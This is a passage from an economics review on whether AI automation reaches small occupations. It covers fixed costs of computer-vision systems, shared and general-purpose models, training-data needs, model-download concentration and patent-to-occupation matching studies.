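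For the second, Li and colleagues measure work as the removal of uncertainty. Let H<sub>task</sub> be the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H<sub>req</sub> the uncertainty left after a competent worker has done the job, and H<sub>AI</sub> the uncertainty left after the AI system has looked. The share of the visual work that the system saves is

r = (H<sub>task</sub> − H<sub>AI</sub>) / (H<sub>task</sub> − H<sub>req</sub>)

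with a maximum of 1. Suppose an inspector sorts parts into sound and defective, and half are defective. The initial uncertainty is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If a competent inspector gets it down to 0.10 and the AI system gets it down to 0.20, the system has done 0.49 of the 0.59 required, and r is 83 percent.

This step assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. Li and colleagues support this assumption with psychology experiments in which people took longer to react when they had more answers to choose from. But an inspector who still has to pick up and look at every part may save much less than 83 percent of the time. Li and colleagues also mention an experiment in which an AI system's predictions did not always make radiologists' diagnoses more accurate.

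For the third, they ran an experiment of their own. They took a vision model that already recognized 500 kinds of objects and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on examples of a new task. They tried 80 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of possible answers, which gave them 4,000 observations. They then fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from the resources that went into training it:

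H<sub>AI</sub> = K × (α/D^a + β/N^b + σ/M^c + G)

D is the number of training images, N the number of training steps and M the size of the model. The other letters are constants that depend on how many possible answers the task has. Each fraction shrinks as its input grows, but more and more slowly. For a task with ten possible answers, b is 0.43, so doubling the training steps cuts the second fraction by about 26 percent. Doubling the steps again cuts what is left by about 26 percent, which is a smaller reduction than the first.

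The table shows the share of visual work saved by a small project and by a larger one with four times as many images, five times as many training steps and a model 20 times as large.

| Possible answers | Small project | Larger project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 10 | 86% | 96% |
| 100 | 70% | 89% |
| 500 | 35% | 75% |

For a simple yes-or-no judgment, the small project automates most of the work, and the much larger one adds 11 percentage points. An employer with few workers on the task may sensibly automate 80 percent of it and leave the rest to people, while an employer with thousands would save enough on the last 20 percent to pay for a better system.

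Engineers cost the same for every task. Li and colleagues put this cost at $3.49 million over five years, of which $2.14 million is for building the system and the rest for maintenance. Training images are an additional cost. At the default values in their cost model, each image costs $6.19 over the life of the system, because several people have to label it and the employer replaces the images six times a year. A set of 100,000 images would cost about $619,000.

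The $3.49 million comes from a single project, in which IBM built a client a forecasting system that did not use computer vision. The team had six IBM engineers, at $40,000 a month each, and four of the client's. Svanberg and colleagues based their cost estimate on this project, and Li and colleagues adjusted it for the growth in technical workers' pay since 2018. Both papers also count the full engineering cost separately for each task, although a company that has automated one kind of inspection could probably reuse some of the code for the next.

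### How sharing a system changes the result

Li and colleagues calculated how much pay goes to vision tasks that would be worth automating if a system could serve one firm, one industry or the whole country. In every case, the system serves only workers who do the same task in the same occupation. An industry group is one of about 300 fairly narrow categories in the standard industry classification, while subsectors and sectors are broader.

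| One system serves | Share of vision-task pay worth automating |
|---|---|
| A single firm | 10.8% |
| An industry group | 96.7% |
| A subsector | 98.3% |
| A sector | 99.1% |
| The whole economy | 99.6% |

Nearly all of the increase comes from the first step. Once all the firms in an industry group share a system, sharing it more widely adds little.

At the scale of a single firm, Li and colleagues' result is 10.8 percent, less than half of the 23 percent that Svanberg and colleagues found, even though Li and colleagues allow for partial automation, which should raise it. They assume higher engineering costs and more frequent retraining. They also assume that every firm employs the same mix of occupations as its industry, whereas Svanberg and colleagues assume that a typical workplace has only about ten occupations. Li and colleagues' assumption spreads each occupation over more firms,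 so fewer firms have enough workers in any one occupation to make automation worthwhile. The lower figure therefore reflects different methods, and doesn't mean that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest choice even in the long run, but their figures support this only when firms build their own systems. Partial automation then accounts for 8.4 of the 10.8 percent. When one system serves the whole economy, 95.8 percent of vision-task pay is worth automating fully, and partial automation accounts for less than 4 percent.

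The figures for shared systems are also upper limits. Both papers count a task as worth automating if the total saving exceeds the total cost, as though every employer bought the system and the developer kept the whole saving. By that test, automating wood patternmakers' inspections is slightly worthwhile. A seller that kept a quarter of the saving and reached a fifth of the market would collect only 5 percent of the total, so the total saving would have to be 20 times the cost for the seller to break even.

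One system will not always suit a whole industry either. A model that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, although O\*NET treats reading the two as one task. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted to identify its own parts from photos of broken ones that customers sent in. An outside developer is unlikely to have pictures of all of that company's parts, let alone every other company's. Firms may also refuse to share images that competitors could use.

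Svanberg and colleagues simulated how quickly sharing might spread. If the market each system served grew by 20 percent a year, a lot of automation would happen within a decade. At 5 percent a year, it would take several decades.

### Small firms and small occupations

People who argue that AI will skip small markets sometimes confuse small firms with small occupations. Bakers are a large occupation, but many work in small firms. No single bakery can pay for a vision system, but all bakeries together easily can. Wood patternmakers are a small occupation, so even a company that employed all of them would have little reason to automate 6 percent of their work.

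Sharing a system between firms removes the first obstacle but not the second. The jump from 10.8 to 96.7 percent shows that small firms are the main reason vision tasks are not worth automating one firm at a time. It is much weaker evidence about small occupations, because the percentages are shares of pay, and the roughly 200 niche occupations account for less than 2 percent of US wages.

When a system serves one industry group, 3.3 percent of vision-task pay is not worth automating. If vision tasks are as common in niche occupations as elsewhere, developers could ignore all 200 niche occupations and 96.7 percent of vision-task pay could still be worth automating. When a system serves the whole economy, only 0.4 percent is not worth automating. That is probably too little to include all the niche occupations, but it could easily include the smallest.

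Li and colleagues find that when each firm builds its own system, more than 99.99 percent of firms automate nothing. The United States has about six million firms with employees, so fewer than about 600 of them would account for the entire 10.8 percent of pay.

At the scale of an industry group, where 96.7 percent of pay is worth automating, 10.6 percent of groups adopt partial automation. The other 89.4 percent includes groups that automate fully. In the groups that automate partially, the systems take over 93 percent of the visual work on average.

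When a whole industry group shares a vision system, transportation security screeners have the largest share of working time worth automating, at 24 percent. Gambling surveillance officers (17 percent), orthodontists (16 percent), and cartographers and photogrammetrists (15 percent) are also near the top. None of these is among the country's largest occupations. They rank high because so much of their work consists of looking at things. Some other occupations have vision tasks, but none worth automating even at this scale.

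A task can also fail to be worth automating because it is complicated, so those zeros aren't necessarily the neglected niches that the market-size argument predicts. Li and colleagues compare security screeners with zoologists and wildlife biologists. Screeners spend 24.4 percent of their time on vision tasks, none of which involves more than 15 possible answers, and almost all of that time is worth automating fully. Zoologists spend 13.2 percent of their time on two vision tasks, such as identifying animals, which involve more than 250 possible answers each. Less than half of that time is worth automating, and none of it fully. The difference comes more from technological opportunity than from the size of the occupation.

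The complexity estimates behind this comparison are rough. The figure of 260 possible answers for identifying animals is the midpoint of 20 to 500, a range the researchers gave GPT-4o as an example in its instructions. The paper lists only one possible answer for the task of watching for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at checkpoints, which would leave screeners nothing to decide.

A small occupation can also be spread over many industries. At the scale of an industry group, the model splits the occupation into pieces and tests whether each piece is large enough to justify the cost of its own system. A few thousand people who do the same work in 20 industries might be too few in each industry to justify a separate system, but easily enough to justify a shared one. Small occupations may therefore gain more than large ones from the last steps in the table, even though those steps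 add only 2.9 percentage points in all.

Sharing a system across occupations could spread its fixed cost further, as in the earlier case of correspondence clerks and customer service. Svanberg and colleagues note that a doctor and a nurse who both read X-rays might use the same system. Neither paper includes sharing across occupations in its results.

### How much of the variation comes from scale

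In *AI and Scale*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much scale matters compared with other factors. In their model, training an AI system for a task has a fixed cost that using human labor doesn't. Workers may therefore be cheaper for a firm that does little of the task, even if AI is cheaper for a firm that does a lot of it.

AI's comparative advantage in a task is how favorable its costs are relative to workers' costs on that task, compared with other tasks. Scale accounts for about 63 percent of the variation in this advantage across vision tasks. The rest comes from other differences between tasks, such as how much computing each judgment takes.

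In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, scale accounted for "roughly three-quarters" of the variation, compared with 63 percent in the May version. The change of about 12 percentage points suggests that the estimate is sensitive to how the economists set up the model, though scale accounts for more than half in both versions.

Scale here means how much of a task is done within the firm deciding whether to automate it, not the occupation's national wage bill. A small occupation concentrated in a few big companies may therefore have more scale than a large one scattered over tiny firms. The 63 percent figure is good evidence that fixed costs matter for vision tasks, but it doesn't mean that an occupation's size explains 63 percent of the variation in which occupations AI reaches.

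Lashkari and colleagues also project that firms will adopt vision AI quickly as computing gets cheaper. They expect that by 2035, 23 percent of firms will use it and those firms will employ 60 percent of workers, so adopters would still be much larger than average.

That is far more adoption than in the single-firm case of Li and colleagues, where fewer than one firm in 10,000 automates anything. Lashkari and colleagues set up their model to match the share of US firms that used computer vision in 2023, then let computing costs fall. Li and colleagues start from the cost of the IBM project and ask who could afford it today. If many firms already use computer vision, most must be paying much less than $3.49 million per task, perhaps because they buy finished products.

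### Modeled adoption and actual adoption

None of these papers examines a real company's decision about whether to automate a small occupation. The percentages are calculations of what firms would do if they minimized costs and the cost estimates were right. The papers are also not independent of each other, because Wensu Li and Neil Thompson worked on all of them, and all three rely on similar scaling laws.

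Large firms have also adopted AI more often in practice. Svanberg and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kristina McElheran and colleagues, which found that fewer than 6 percent of US firms used AI-related technologies, but that these firms had 18 percent of all employees. One would expect this if AI has a fixed cost, but large firms may also have had better data, more engineers or more tasks to try it on.

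Svanberg and colleagues tested their estimates against unemployment between 2010 and 2020. They calculated how many vision tasks each broad group of occupations had and how close those tasks were to being worth automating. Together, the two measures explained 10.9 percent of the variation in the risk of unemployment, slightly more than the best earlier measure in their comparison. However, the broad groups mix large and small occupations. The test also combines exposure with cost, so it can't show whether the cost estimates add anything. And it covers years in which few firms used computer vision, so the measures may reflect other reasons people in those occupations lost their jobs.

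The estimates of 23 and 10.8 percent also exclude any benefit from AI beyond saved labor, such as catching more spoiled ingredients than a baker would. Svanberg and colleagues found that doubling the value of the work would raise the share worth automating in single firms from 23 to 30 percent. In a small occupation where goods are expensive or mistakes are dangerous, AI could far more than double the value of the work, and the wage bill would then be a poor guide to what employers would pay.

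The largest limit is that the estimates cover only computer vision. Li and colleagues expect the same reasoning to apply to language models, because these also need more and more resources for each gain in accuracy. Svanberg and colleagues also expect it to apply, but note that language skills carry over between settings more easily than visual ones, and that firms usually already have plenty of text but may have to install cameras to get images. Both differences would lower the fixed cost of automating one more task, so smaller occupations would be worth serving.

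## What general-purpose models change about fixed costs

The vision studies treated every system as a separate project for one kind of worker, but a large language model is the same product whether the buyer is a lawyer, a hotel clerk or a watch repairer.

Economists call an invention like this a general-purpose technology. Such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving for a long time, and makes it easier for people in those industries to invent things of their own. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a 1995 paper, using the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as examples.

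When chips improve, companies design more products that use them, and those products make it worth designing better chips. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg argued that the companies that develop such a technology and those that build products with it both invest too little, because each ignores the benefit to the other. A company that sells AI software to court reporters slightly increases demand for the underlying language model, but the model's developer collects the extra revenue.

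### The cost of one more occupation

Let W be an occupation's annual wage bill, F the fixed cost of automating it from scratch, and s the seller's income over the system's lifetime, after running costs, as a share of W. By the same break-even test as for vision systems, the smallest occupation worth serving has a wage bill of

W = F / s

A general-purpose model splits the fixed cost in two. The shared cost, F<sub>0</sub>, pays for abilities that many occupations use, such as reading and writing. The occupation-specific cost, f, pays for whatever one occupation still needs after the general model exists. Building the general model is worthwhile if

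sum of (sW − f) over all occupations served > F<sub>0</sub>

The income that repays F<sub>0</sub> can come from any occupation. Once the developer has spent that money, leaving out watch repairers won't recover any of it, so the only question about watch repairers is whether sW is greater than f. The threshold becomes

W = f / s

It falls as far as f does, and it disappears only if f is close to zero.

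Often one company trains the model and another adapts it to an occupation. The second company pays the first for each use, at a price that helps recover F<sub>0</sub>. This charge is a running cost, so it lowers s. If it takes a fifth of the second company's income, the threshold rises by a quarter in every occupation.

### An example with invented numbers

The wage bills in this example are real, but everything else is invented. Suppose that an AI system can do 20 percent of an occupation's work, a fifth of employers buy it, the seller keeps a quarter of the saving, and the system lasts five years. Ignoring interest and running costs, s is

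0.2 × 0.2 × 0.25 × 5 = 0.05

Suppose also that automating an occupation from scratch costs $100 million. The table shows which occupations would be worth serving at that cost, and at two possible values of f.

| Occupation | Seller's income over five years | From scratch, $100 million | f = $5 million | f = $500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | $6 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
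| Court reporters | $51 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correspondence clerks | $10 million | No | Yes | Yes |
| Watch and clock repairers | $4.6 million | No | No | Yes |
| Wood patternmakers | $0.6 million | No | No | Yes |
| *Smallest wage bill worth serving* | | *$2 billion* | *$100 million* | *$10 million* |

Software developers would bring in another $12.5 billion, so together with customer service representatives they could cover the cost of a $10 billion general model. AI developers would build the model even if niche occupations didn't exist. But they would then design it for the large occupations that pay for it, and it might not do the tasks of small ones well.

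How much that matters depends on spillovers. Let T be the cost of teaching a system an occupation's tasks from nothing, σ (sigma) the share of that teaching that the general model has already had through work on other tasks, and d all the other occupation-specific costs, such as testing and sales. Then

f = (1 − σ)T + d

If T is $95 million and d is $5 million, the threshold changes with σ as follows.

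| Share of the teaching already done (σ) | f | Smallest wage bill worth serving |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $5 million | $100 million |
| 90% | $14.5 million | $290 million |
| 50% | $52.5 million | $1.05 billion |
| 0% | $100 million | $2 billion |

Even with a general model that has 90 percent of the necessary abilities, the threshold would be almost three times as high as with one that has all of them. At 50 percent, court reporters would fall just short of the threshold. σ will also differ between occupations. For correspondence clerks it is probably close to 100 percent, because their work is similar to customer service. For watch repairers it may be high for writing estimates and very low for using a lathe.

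### What the occupation-specific cost pays for

*The last mile problem in AI*, a 2024 Brookings article, also separates the cost of training a general model from the cost of customizing it. It concludes that ready-made vision models hadn't removed the need for expensive customization. AI can reduce some of that expense more easily than the rest.

Data is often the first expense. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us*, a report on a workshop of economists, gives the example of a bank that wants to replace its customer service representatives with a chatbot. The bank has to fine-tune a model on its private data and obtain computers to run it. It can rent the computers from a cloud provider as needed, which turns most of the computing expense into a running cost. Fine-tuning is still a fixed cost, and may not be worth paying if few customers use the chatbot.

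A company can sometimes avoid fine-tuning by giving the model the relevant documents with each request. AI can also write practice examples for a new task, but models trained only on AI-written data often do worse than models whose training includes some human work, according to *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. This limitation is a bigger problem for trades whose members have written little down.

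Integration means connecting the model to the software and equipment that an occupation already uses. AI reduces this cost most directly, because much of the work is programming. In the vision example, where nearly all of the fixed cost was engineering, the break-even wage bill was about $42 million if every employer bought the system. If AI cut the engineering cost by 90 percent, the break-even wage bill would fall to about $4 million, which is low enough to include wood patternmakers. Even with that cut, it would be about $21 million if only a fifth of employers bought the system, which is too high to include them.

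Firms can also avoid engineering by buying a finished product. In research on French firms described by MIT FutureTech, Flavio Calvino and Luca Fontanelli found that firms that develop their own AI tend to be larger than those that buy it. This fits the idea that in-house development has a higher fixed cost.

As programming gets cheaper, other expenses make up a larger share of the fixed cost f. Brookings warns that if data or staff costs fall more slowly than computing costs, they will become the bottleneck.

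Testing is one of the fixed costs that are hard to reduce. An AI system can run thousands of trial cases overnight, but someone who knows the trade has to decide which answers are good enough. That takes about as long for a trade of a thousand people as for one of a million, and it may have to happen again whenever a better model comes out. Andrey Fradkin and his coauthors found that many customers of OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, kept using old models after new ones appeared, even though switching was easy. This may be because trying out a replacement is expensive, or because customers had built their software around the old model.

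Legal costs aren't lower for smaller occupations either. In the United States, software that diagnoses disease generally needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration, however many specialists will use it. AI can draft the application, but it can't grant the clearance or be held liable for a mistake. A seller may avoid some of these costs by selling the software as an assistant to a licensed worker who remains responsible for the result, though the employer then saves less on wages.

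Sales costs depend more on the number of customers than on the wage bill. Under the earlier assumptions, the seller earns a quarter of a year's pay for each worker whose employer buys the system, or about $17,700 for a watch repairer. Suppose each sales attempt costs $2,000 and one in five succeeds. A sale then costs $10,000 on average, more than half of what the seller would earn from a one-person shop. The seller would earn $5.8 million from a call center with 500 representatives, so the same cost would hardly matter. AI could make sales cheaper by answering customers' questions, but a watch repairer would still have to find time to read the offer and decide whether to trust it.

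Small markets can still attract sellers if the work is valuable enough. Brookings cites NavTech's diamond classification tool as an example of a system many firms can share. Few people classify diamonds for a living, but their mistakes can be expensive.

### Workers who build their own tools

A worker who builds a tool for their own use has no sales costs and avoids much of the cost of data and testing, because they already know the work and can see whether the tool helps. Suppose a watch repairer spends 20 hours with a general AI model making a program that finds replacement parts and drafts estimates, and it saves an hour a week. The repairer recovers the time in 20 weeks, regardless of the occupation's size or total wage bill.

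Having each worker build their own tool would be a wasteful way to automate a whole occupation. If all 1,310 watch repairers on US payrolls spent 20 hours each, the total would be 26,200 hours, while a single shared program might take a few hundred. But nobody would have to find customers or raise money first. Because no company would sell these tools, watch repair would still look unautomated in a list of AI products.

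A tool like this is more likely to help with a job than to replace the person who does it. It also works only if the general model can already do the task, or can write a program that does. If the model needs special training in watch repair, one repairer can't afford it.

### Does ability spread across occupations?

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested how well language models do the written work of nearly every kind of occupation. They started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to select 11,768 on which a language model might save a worker at least 10 percent of their time, which removed most purely physical work. They then used GPT-5 to write short assignments based on these tasks, each with all the information needed to complete it.

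The researchers gave the assignments to 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked for answers of up to 700 words. US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an assignment was realistic, then rated five models' answers to it on a scale of 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The researchers didn't tell the workers that AI had written the answers.

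The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. Across all models, 60 percent of answers were acceptable without edits. About 50 percent were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27 percent were better. The table shows the share of acceptable answers in some of the 22 job families (broad groups of occupations).

| Job family | Acceptable without edits | Average time a person would need |
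|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
| Production | 67.9% | 3.3 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

The models did better at the written work of mechanics and factory workers than at work in software and finance, even though software and finance have very large wage bills. If models had learned only the work that developers had most reason to teach them, one would expect the opposite order. The study left out the repairs themselves, so it doesn't show that AI is better at repairing an engine than at programming.

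The study's title refers to two ways AI might improve. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from failing at nearly all tasks of a certain length to succeeding at nearly all of them. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually at many tasks at once. The results look like a rising tide. The researchers' fitted curve gives a success rate of about 68 percent for a 10-minute task and 55 percent for a 1,000-minute task, which is almost 17 hours. Earlier research by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found a much steeper drop, mostly on programming and research tasks.

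The best evidence for spillovers is that models from 2025 did better than models from 2023 and 2024 by similar amounts in most job families, and on both short and long tasks. The leading models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most of these tasks by 2030 if progress continues at the same pace, which they consider a fast scenario.

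An earlier version, from March 2026, used only about 17,000 ratings. In it, Mertens and colleagues estimated that leading models' success rate on three- to four-hour tasks rose from 50 percent in mid-2024 to 65 percent by late 2025. Their estimates of the speed of improvement have since changed, but they found broad improvement in both versions.

Broad improvement could also have come from AI developers buying training material for many job families at once, which the study can't distinguish from spillovers. It seems unlikely that they bought material for each of thousands of tasks, but a task could benefit from material made for a similar one, which would itself be a spillover.

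The results are also grouped by job family rather than by occupation size. Repair workers include both car mechanics and watch repairers, so a good result may come mostly from the mechanics. The researchers recruited raters through a survey website, where members of tiny trades must be hard to find, so the 6,648 tasks may underrepresent small occupations. The entire farming, fishing and forestry family had only 175 ratings.

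Every assignment came with the necessary information, so the study mainly measures the capability that the shared cost paid for. It leaves out the expense of gathering a workplace's records and connecting them to a model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such costs could limit adoption, particularly in smaller firms. Even in late 2025, the leading models reached an 80 percent success rate only on tasks of about five minutes or less, so for longer work an employer would still have to pay someone to find the bad answers.

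### The case that each skill needs its own training

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, doubts that ability spreads so easily. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he pointed out that AI laboratories were teaching their models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. An industry had grown up to supply practice environments for this training. Patel argued that if the models could soon learn on the job as people do, most of that effort would be pointless.

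Patel's main example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had recently been looking at microscope slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that training a model to classify images was a textbook problem. Patel thought this missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and it isn't worth building a new training system for one laboratory's slides and then another for its next small task. Employers value human workers because they don't need "schleppy training loops for every small part of their job". ("Schleppy" means tedious.)

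In terms of the earlier formula, Patel's claim is that σ is low for much of the work that matters. Biologists are not an especially small occupation, but the market for reading one laboratory's slides is tiny. Many large occupations also contain work this specific. For example, a customer service representative has to know one company's products and its unwritten rules about refunds. If that knowledge is the obstacle, it will limit automation in large occupations as well as small ones, and an occupation's wage bill will poorly predict which jobs AI automates first. Lashkari and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about vision, where AI's advantage depends on how much of a task each firm does.

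In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says that teaching a model one skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write examples and grading instructions. It would be hard to find that many in a small trade. Three hundred experts would be almost a quarter of the watch repairers on US payrolls, and the country has fewer than three hundred wood patternmakers.

The cost may be less of a problem. If 300 experts each worked 50 hours at $100 an hour, teaching one skill would cost $1.5 million. With s at 0.05, as before, an occupation's wage bill would need to be $30 million to cover that. But if each of the 19 or so tasks in an average occupation needed separate training, the cost would rise to $28.5 million and the required wage bill to $570 million. These prices are invented, but they show that training each skill separately could make many niche occupations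 too expensive to automate without being a serious obstacle for large ones.

Patel accepts that this kind of training is worth the cost for common tasks, because developers can spread that cost over billions of uses. This is the market-size argument applied to tasks instead of occupations. It implies that the common parts of a job are more exposed to automation than the rare parts, whatever the size of the occupation.

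Beren Millidge, an AI researcher whom Patel quotes, compares the current approach to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which people had to enter specialists' knowledge into a computer piece by piece. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Millidge makes the related claim that much of the progress forecasters credit to better algorithms comes from better data. Millidge is fairly confident of this from experience but offers no detailed evidence.

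### Would larger models or better learning help?

One might hope that a bigger general model would need fewer examples of each skill. Patel's later essay uses a well-known scaling law to argue that this won't be enough. The law predicts a language model's errors from its size, N, and the amount of text in its training, D:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E, A, B, α and β are constants. When a developer divides its computing budget efficiently between size and data, the two fractions are roughly equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size fraction, so the data fraction could double without increasing the error. With the published β of 0.28, the model would then need about a twelfth as much data, close to Patel's estimate of a tenth. Patel puts the gap between people and AI models at a factor of thousands to millions.

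However, this law describes how well a model predicts text similar to its training data. It doesn't predict how many examples a fully trained model needs before it can do a new job, which is the number that affects f. A larger model that has learned more about related work might need far fewer examples.

A reader commenting on Patel's December essay suggests another way around the problem. Training in a wide enough range of practice environments might produce models that can learn an unfamiliar job while doing it, keeping notes as they go. The laboratory in Patel's example would then only need to explain its slides to the model, as it would to a new employee. The commenter also imagines a large group of AI agents that identifies the skills it lacks, builds its own practice environments and trains on them. The group might need a thousand times as much experience as a person, but it could gather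 that experience from tens of thousands of copies at work. This would help less in a small trade such as watch repair, which doesn't have enough work for that many copies.

Forethought expects AI to solve this problem itself, by becoming good enough at research to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples of a job than a person does. Skills don't have to transfer between jobs for this to work. A system trained to play chess is bad at Go, but AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, used a single learning method to master both games. With such an algorithm, f would fall sharply, and small occupations would be automated late rather than never.

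That is a forecast about AI that doesn't exist yet. Even according to the same essay, from September 2026, what models learn through reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) still seems to carry over to other tasks only to a limited extent.

Patel's doubts can be reconciled with the results of Mertens and colleagues. The models in the study were given all the relevant information, while Patel's biologist relies on experience that nobody has written down. General models may therefore be good at the parts of a small occupation that someone can explain in a page of text, and bad at the parts that take months of practice in one workshop. The explainable parts could include most of a correspondence clerk's job but probably much less of a watch repairer's.

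### Many specialized models, few popular ones

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, offers some evidence of how cheap specialization has become. Most of these models are "open-weight", meaning anyone can download and modify them. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models on the site and drew family trees linking each fine-tuned model to the one its maker started from, some of them very large. Many more people can afford to modify an existing model than to train one from scratch.

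Demand is much more concentrated. Kaye, Smith and Thompson tracked the 108,074 most popular models on Hugging Face every week and found that they accounted for 99.5 percent of the site's more than 53 billion downloads. According to Hugging Face (2026), the site had more than 2 million public models by the end of 2025. That would leave about 270 million downloads for the other 1.9 million or so models, an average of roughly 140 each.

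Even among the popular models, the top 1 percent had about 600 times as many downloads as the median model at release, and about 900 times as many six months later. The median model's weekly downloads fell about 68 percent within ten weeks. Kaye and colleagues found that downloads of the most popular models fell much more gradually.

These figures suggest that people will make a specialized model even when hardly anyone wants it. That weakens the assumption that nothing appears in a market too small to repay a developer, since hobbyists and researchers often don't need to make a profit. But turning a model uploaded to a website into a dedicated product still requires testing it, connecting it to a trade's software and persuading people to use it. Cheap fine-tuning doesn't reduce those parts of f.

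The concentration of demand is harder to interpret. Users may prefer general models because these already do specialized work well, in which case f is small and small occupations don't need models of their own. Or the specialized models may be too unreliable or too hard to find. Download counts can't distinguish between these explanations or show how much people use a model after downloading it. Many variants also have nothing to do with occupations, such as compressed copies that run on cheaper computers.

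Specialized models can also increase demand for the general model they are based on. Kaye and colleagues found that when another developer's adaptation of a model first became popular, weekly downloads of the original rose by 76 to 99 percent. Part of this rise might have happened anyway, because developers are more likely to adapt a model that is already attracting attention. But if adaptations do create demand, the company behind a general model has a reason to make it easy to adapt for small markets, even those it would never serve itself.

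## Which occupations patents are aimed at

A low fixed cost makes it possible to serve a small occupation, but inventors still have to try to build something for it. Patents are the longest record of what inventors have tried to build. Schmookler and Scherer sorted them by industry. Sorting them by occupation is harder, because there are millions of patents and few include the name of the job the invention would change, so economists use software to compare the wording of patents with descriptions of people's work.

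### How software matches patents to occupations

The economist Michael Webb applied this idea to AI in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020). Webb's program extracted verbs and their objects from patent titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease", and looked for the same pairs in O\*NET tasks. An occupation whose pairs appear often in AI patents gets a high exposure score. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, Webb compiled 8,000 pairs from 16,400 patents. Well-paid white-collar occupations scored highest. Webb wanted to predict which jobs AI would affect and didn't test whether larger occupations attract more patents.

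Patents and job descriptions often use different words for similar things. Two later studies, *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) and *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), deal with this by using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Words with related meanings have similar lists. For example, "research" and "quantify" aren't synonyms, but each is among the three words whose lists are most similar to the other's.

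The program averages the lists for all the words in a document, giving more weight to words that are common in that document but rare elsewhere. It then compares the patent's average, a, with the occupation's average, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom treats each list as an arrow and divides by the arrows' lengths, so only their directions matter. If a patent were (3, 4) and an occupation (4, 3), the similarity would be 24/25, or 0.96. If the occupation were (4, −3), it would be zero. Real embeddings work the same way but have many more numbers.

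Since every patent has some degree of similarity to every occupation, researchers have to decide what counts as a match.

| Study | Patents | Description of the occupation | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb | AI patents, with separate scores for robots and software | O\*NET tasks | The same verb and object |
| Kogan and colleagues | "Breakthroughs", the top 10 percent for novelty and influence | Tasks from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, an older government reference | The most similar 20 percent of patent–occupation pairs |
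| Autor and colleagues | All US utility patents from 1920 to 2018, weighted by citations | Tasks from the same dictionary and, separately, job titles from the Census Bureau | The most similar 15 percent of pairs in each decade |

The last two cutoffs are relative, so 15 percent of pairs in any decade count as matches, even if no inventor had any occupation in mind. An occupation can therefore match a patent that wasn't aimed at it, just because the two are closer than most pairs.

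RAND (2023), a US research institute, reported that nearly all occupations had some exposure to AI patents by 2020. But a patent for a large industry can share vocabulary with a small trade, so exposure doesn't show that anyone tried to automate that trade's work. RAND also found that exposure to technology patents in general was highest among tasks that workers do less often. This is some evidence against the idea that inventors target the work that takes up the most paid time, though an infrequent task can still be long or expensive.

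### Patents that save labor and patents that add to it

Kogan and colleagues use the kind of task a patent resembles to judge whether it replaces workers or makes them more productive. They had GPT-4 label each task in the dictionary as routine or non-routine, and it labeled about 62 percent as routine. They assume that technology related to routine tasks saves labor and that technology related to non-routine tasks augments it. For example, a patent for processing transactions in a medical savings account closely matches the routine part of an insurance job.

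By this measure, labor-saving technology is most relevant to occupations in the middle of the pay range, while labor-augmenting technology is more relevant to highly paid ones. In the October 2023 version of the study, Kogan and colleagues found that workers at the 90th percentile of exposure to labor-saving patents lost about 2.5 percentage points of earnings over the next five years compared with workers at the median. The matches between patents and occupations therefore seem to reflect real effects of automation.

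Kogan and colleagues don't test whether an occupation's size attracts patents. They want to know what technology does to workers, but they acknowledge that the state of the labor market can also influence which technologies appear. They try to remove this influence, which would include the market-size effect, by using only the part of each occupation's exposure that they can predict from earlier breakthroughs in other fields.

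Autor and colleagues distinguish automation from augmentation differently. They classify a patent as automation if it resembles an occupation's tasks, and as augmentation if it resembles what the occupation produces. They use the job titles that the Census Bureau lists under an occupation to describe what it produces. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail processing machine counts as automation for mail handlers. A 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails counts as augmentation for the group that includes nail technicians, because it gives nail technicians a new service to sell.

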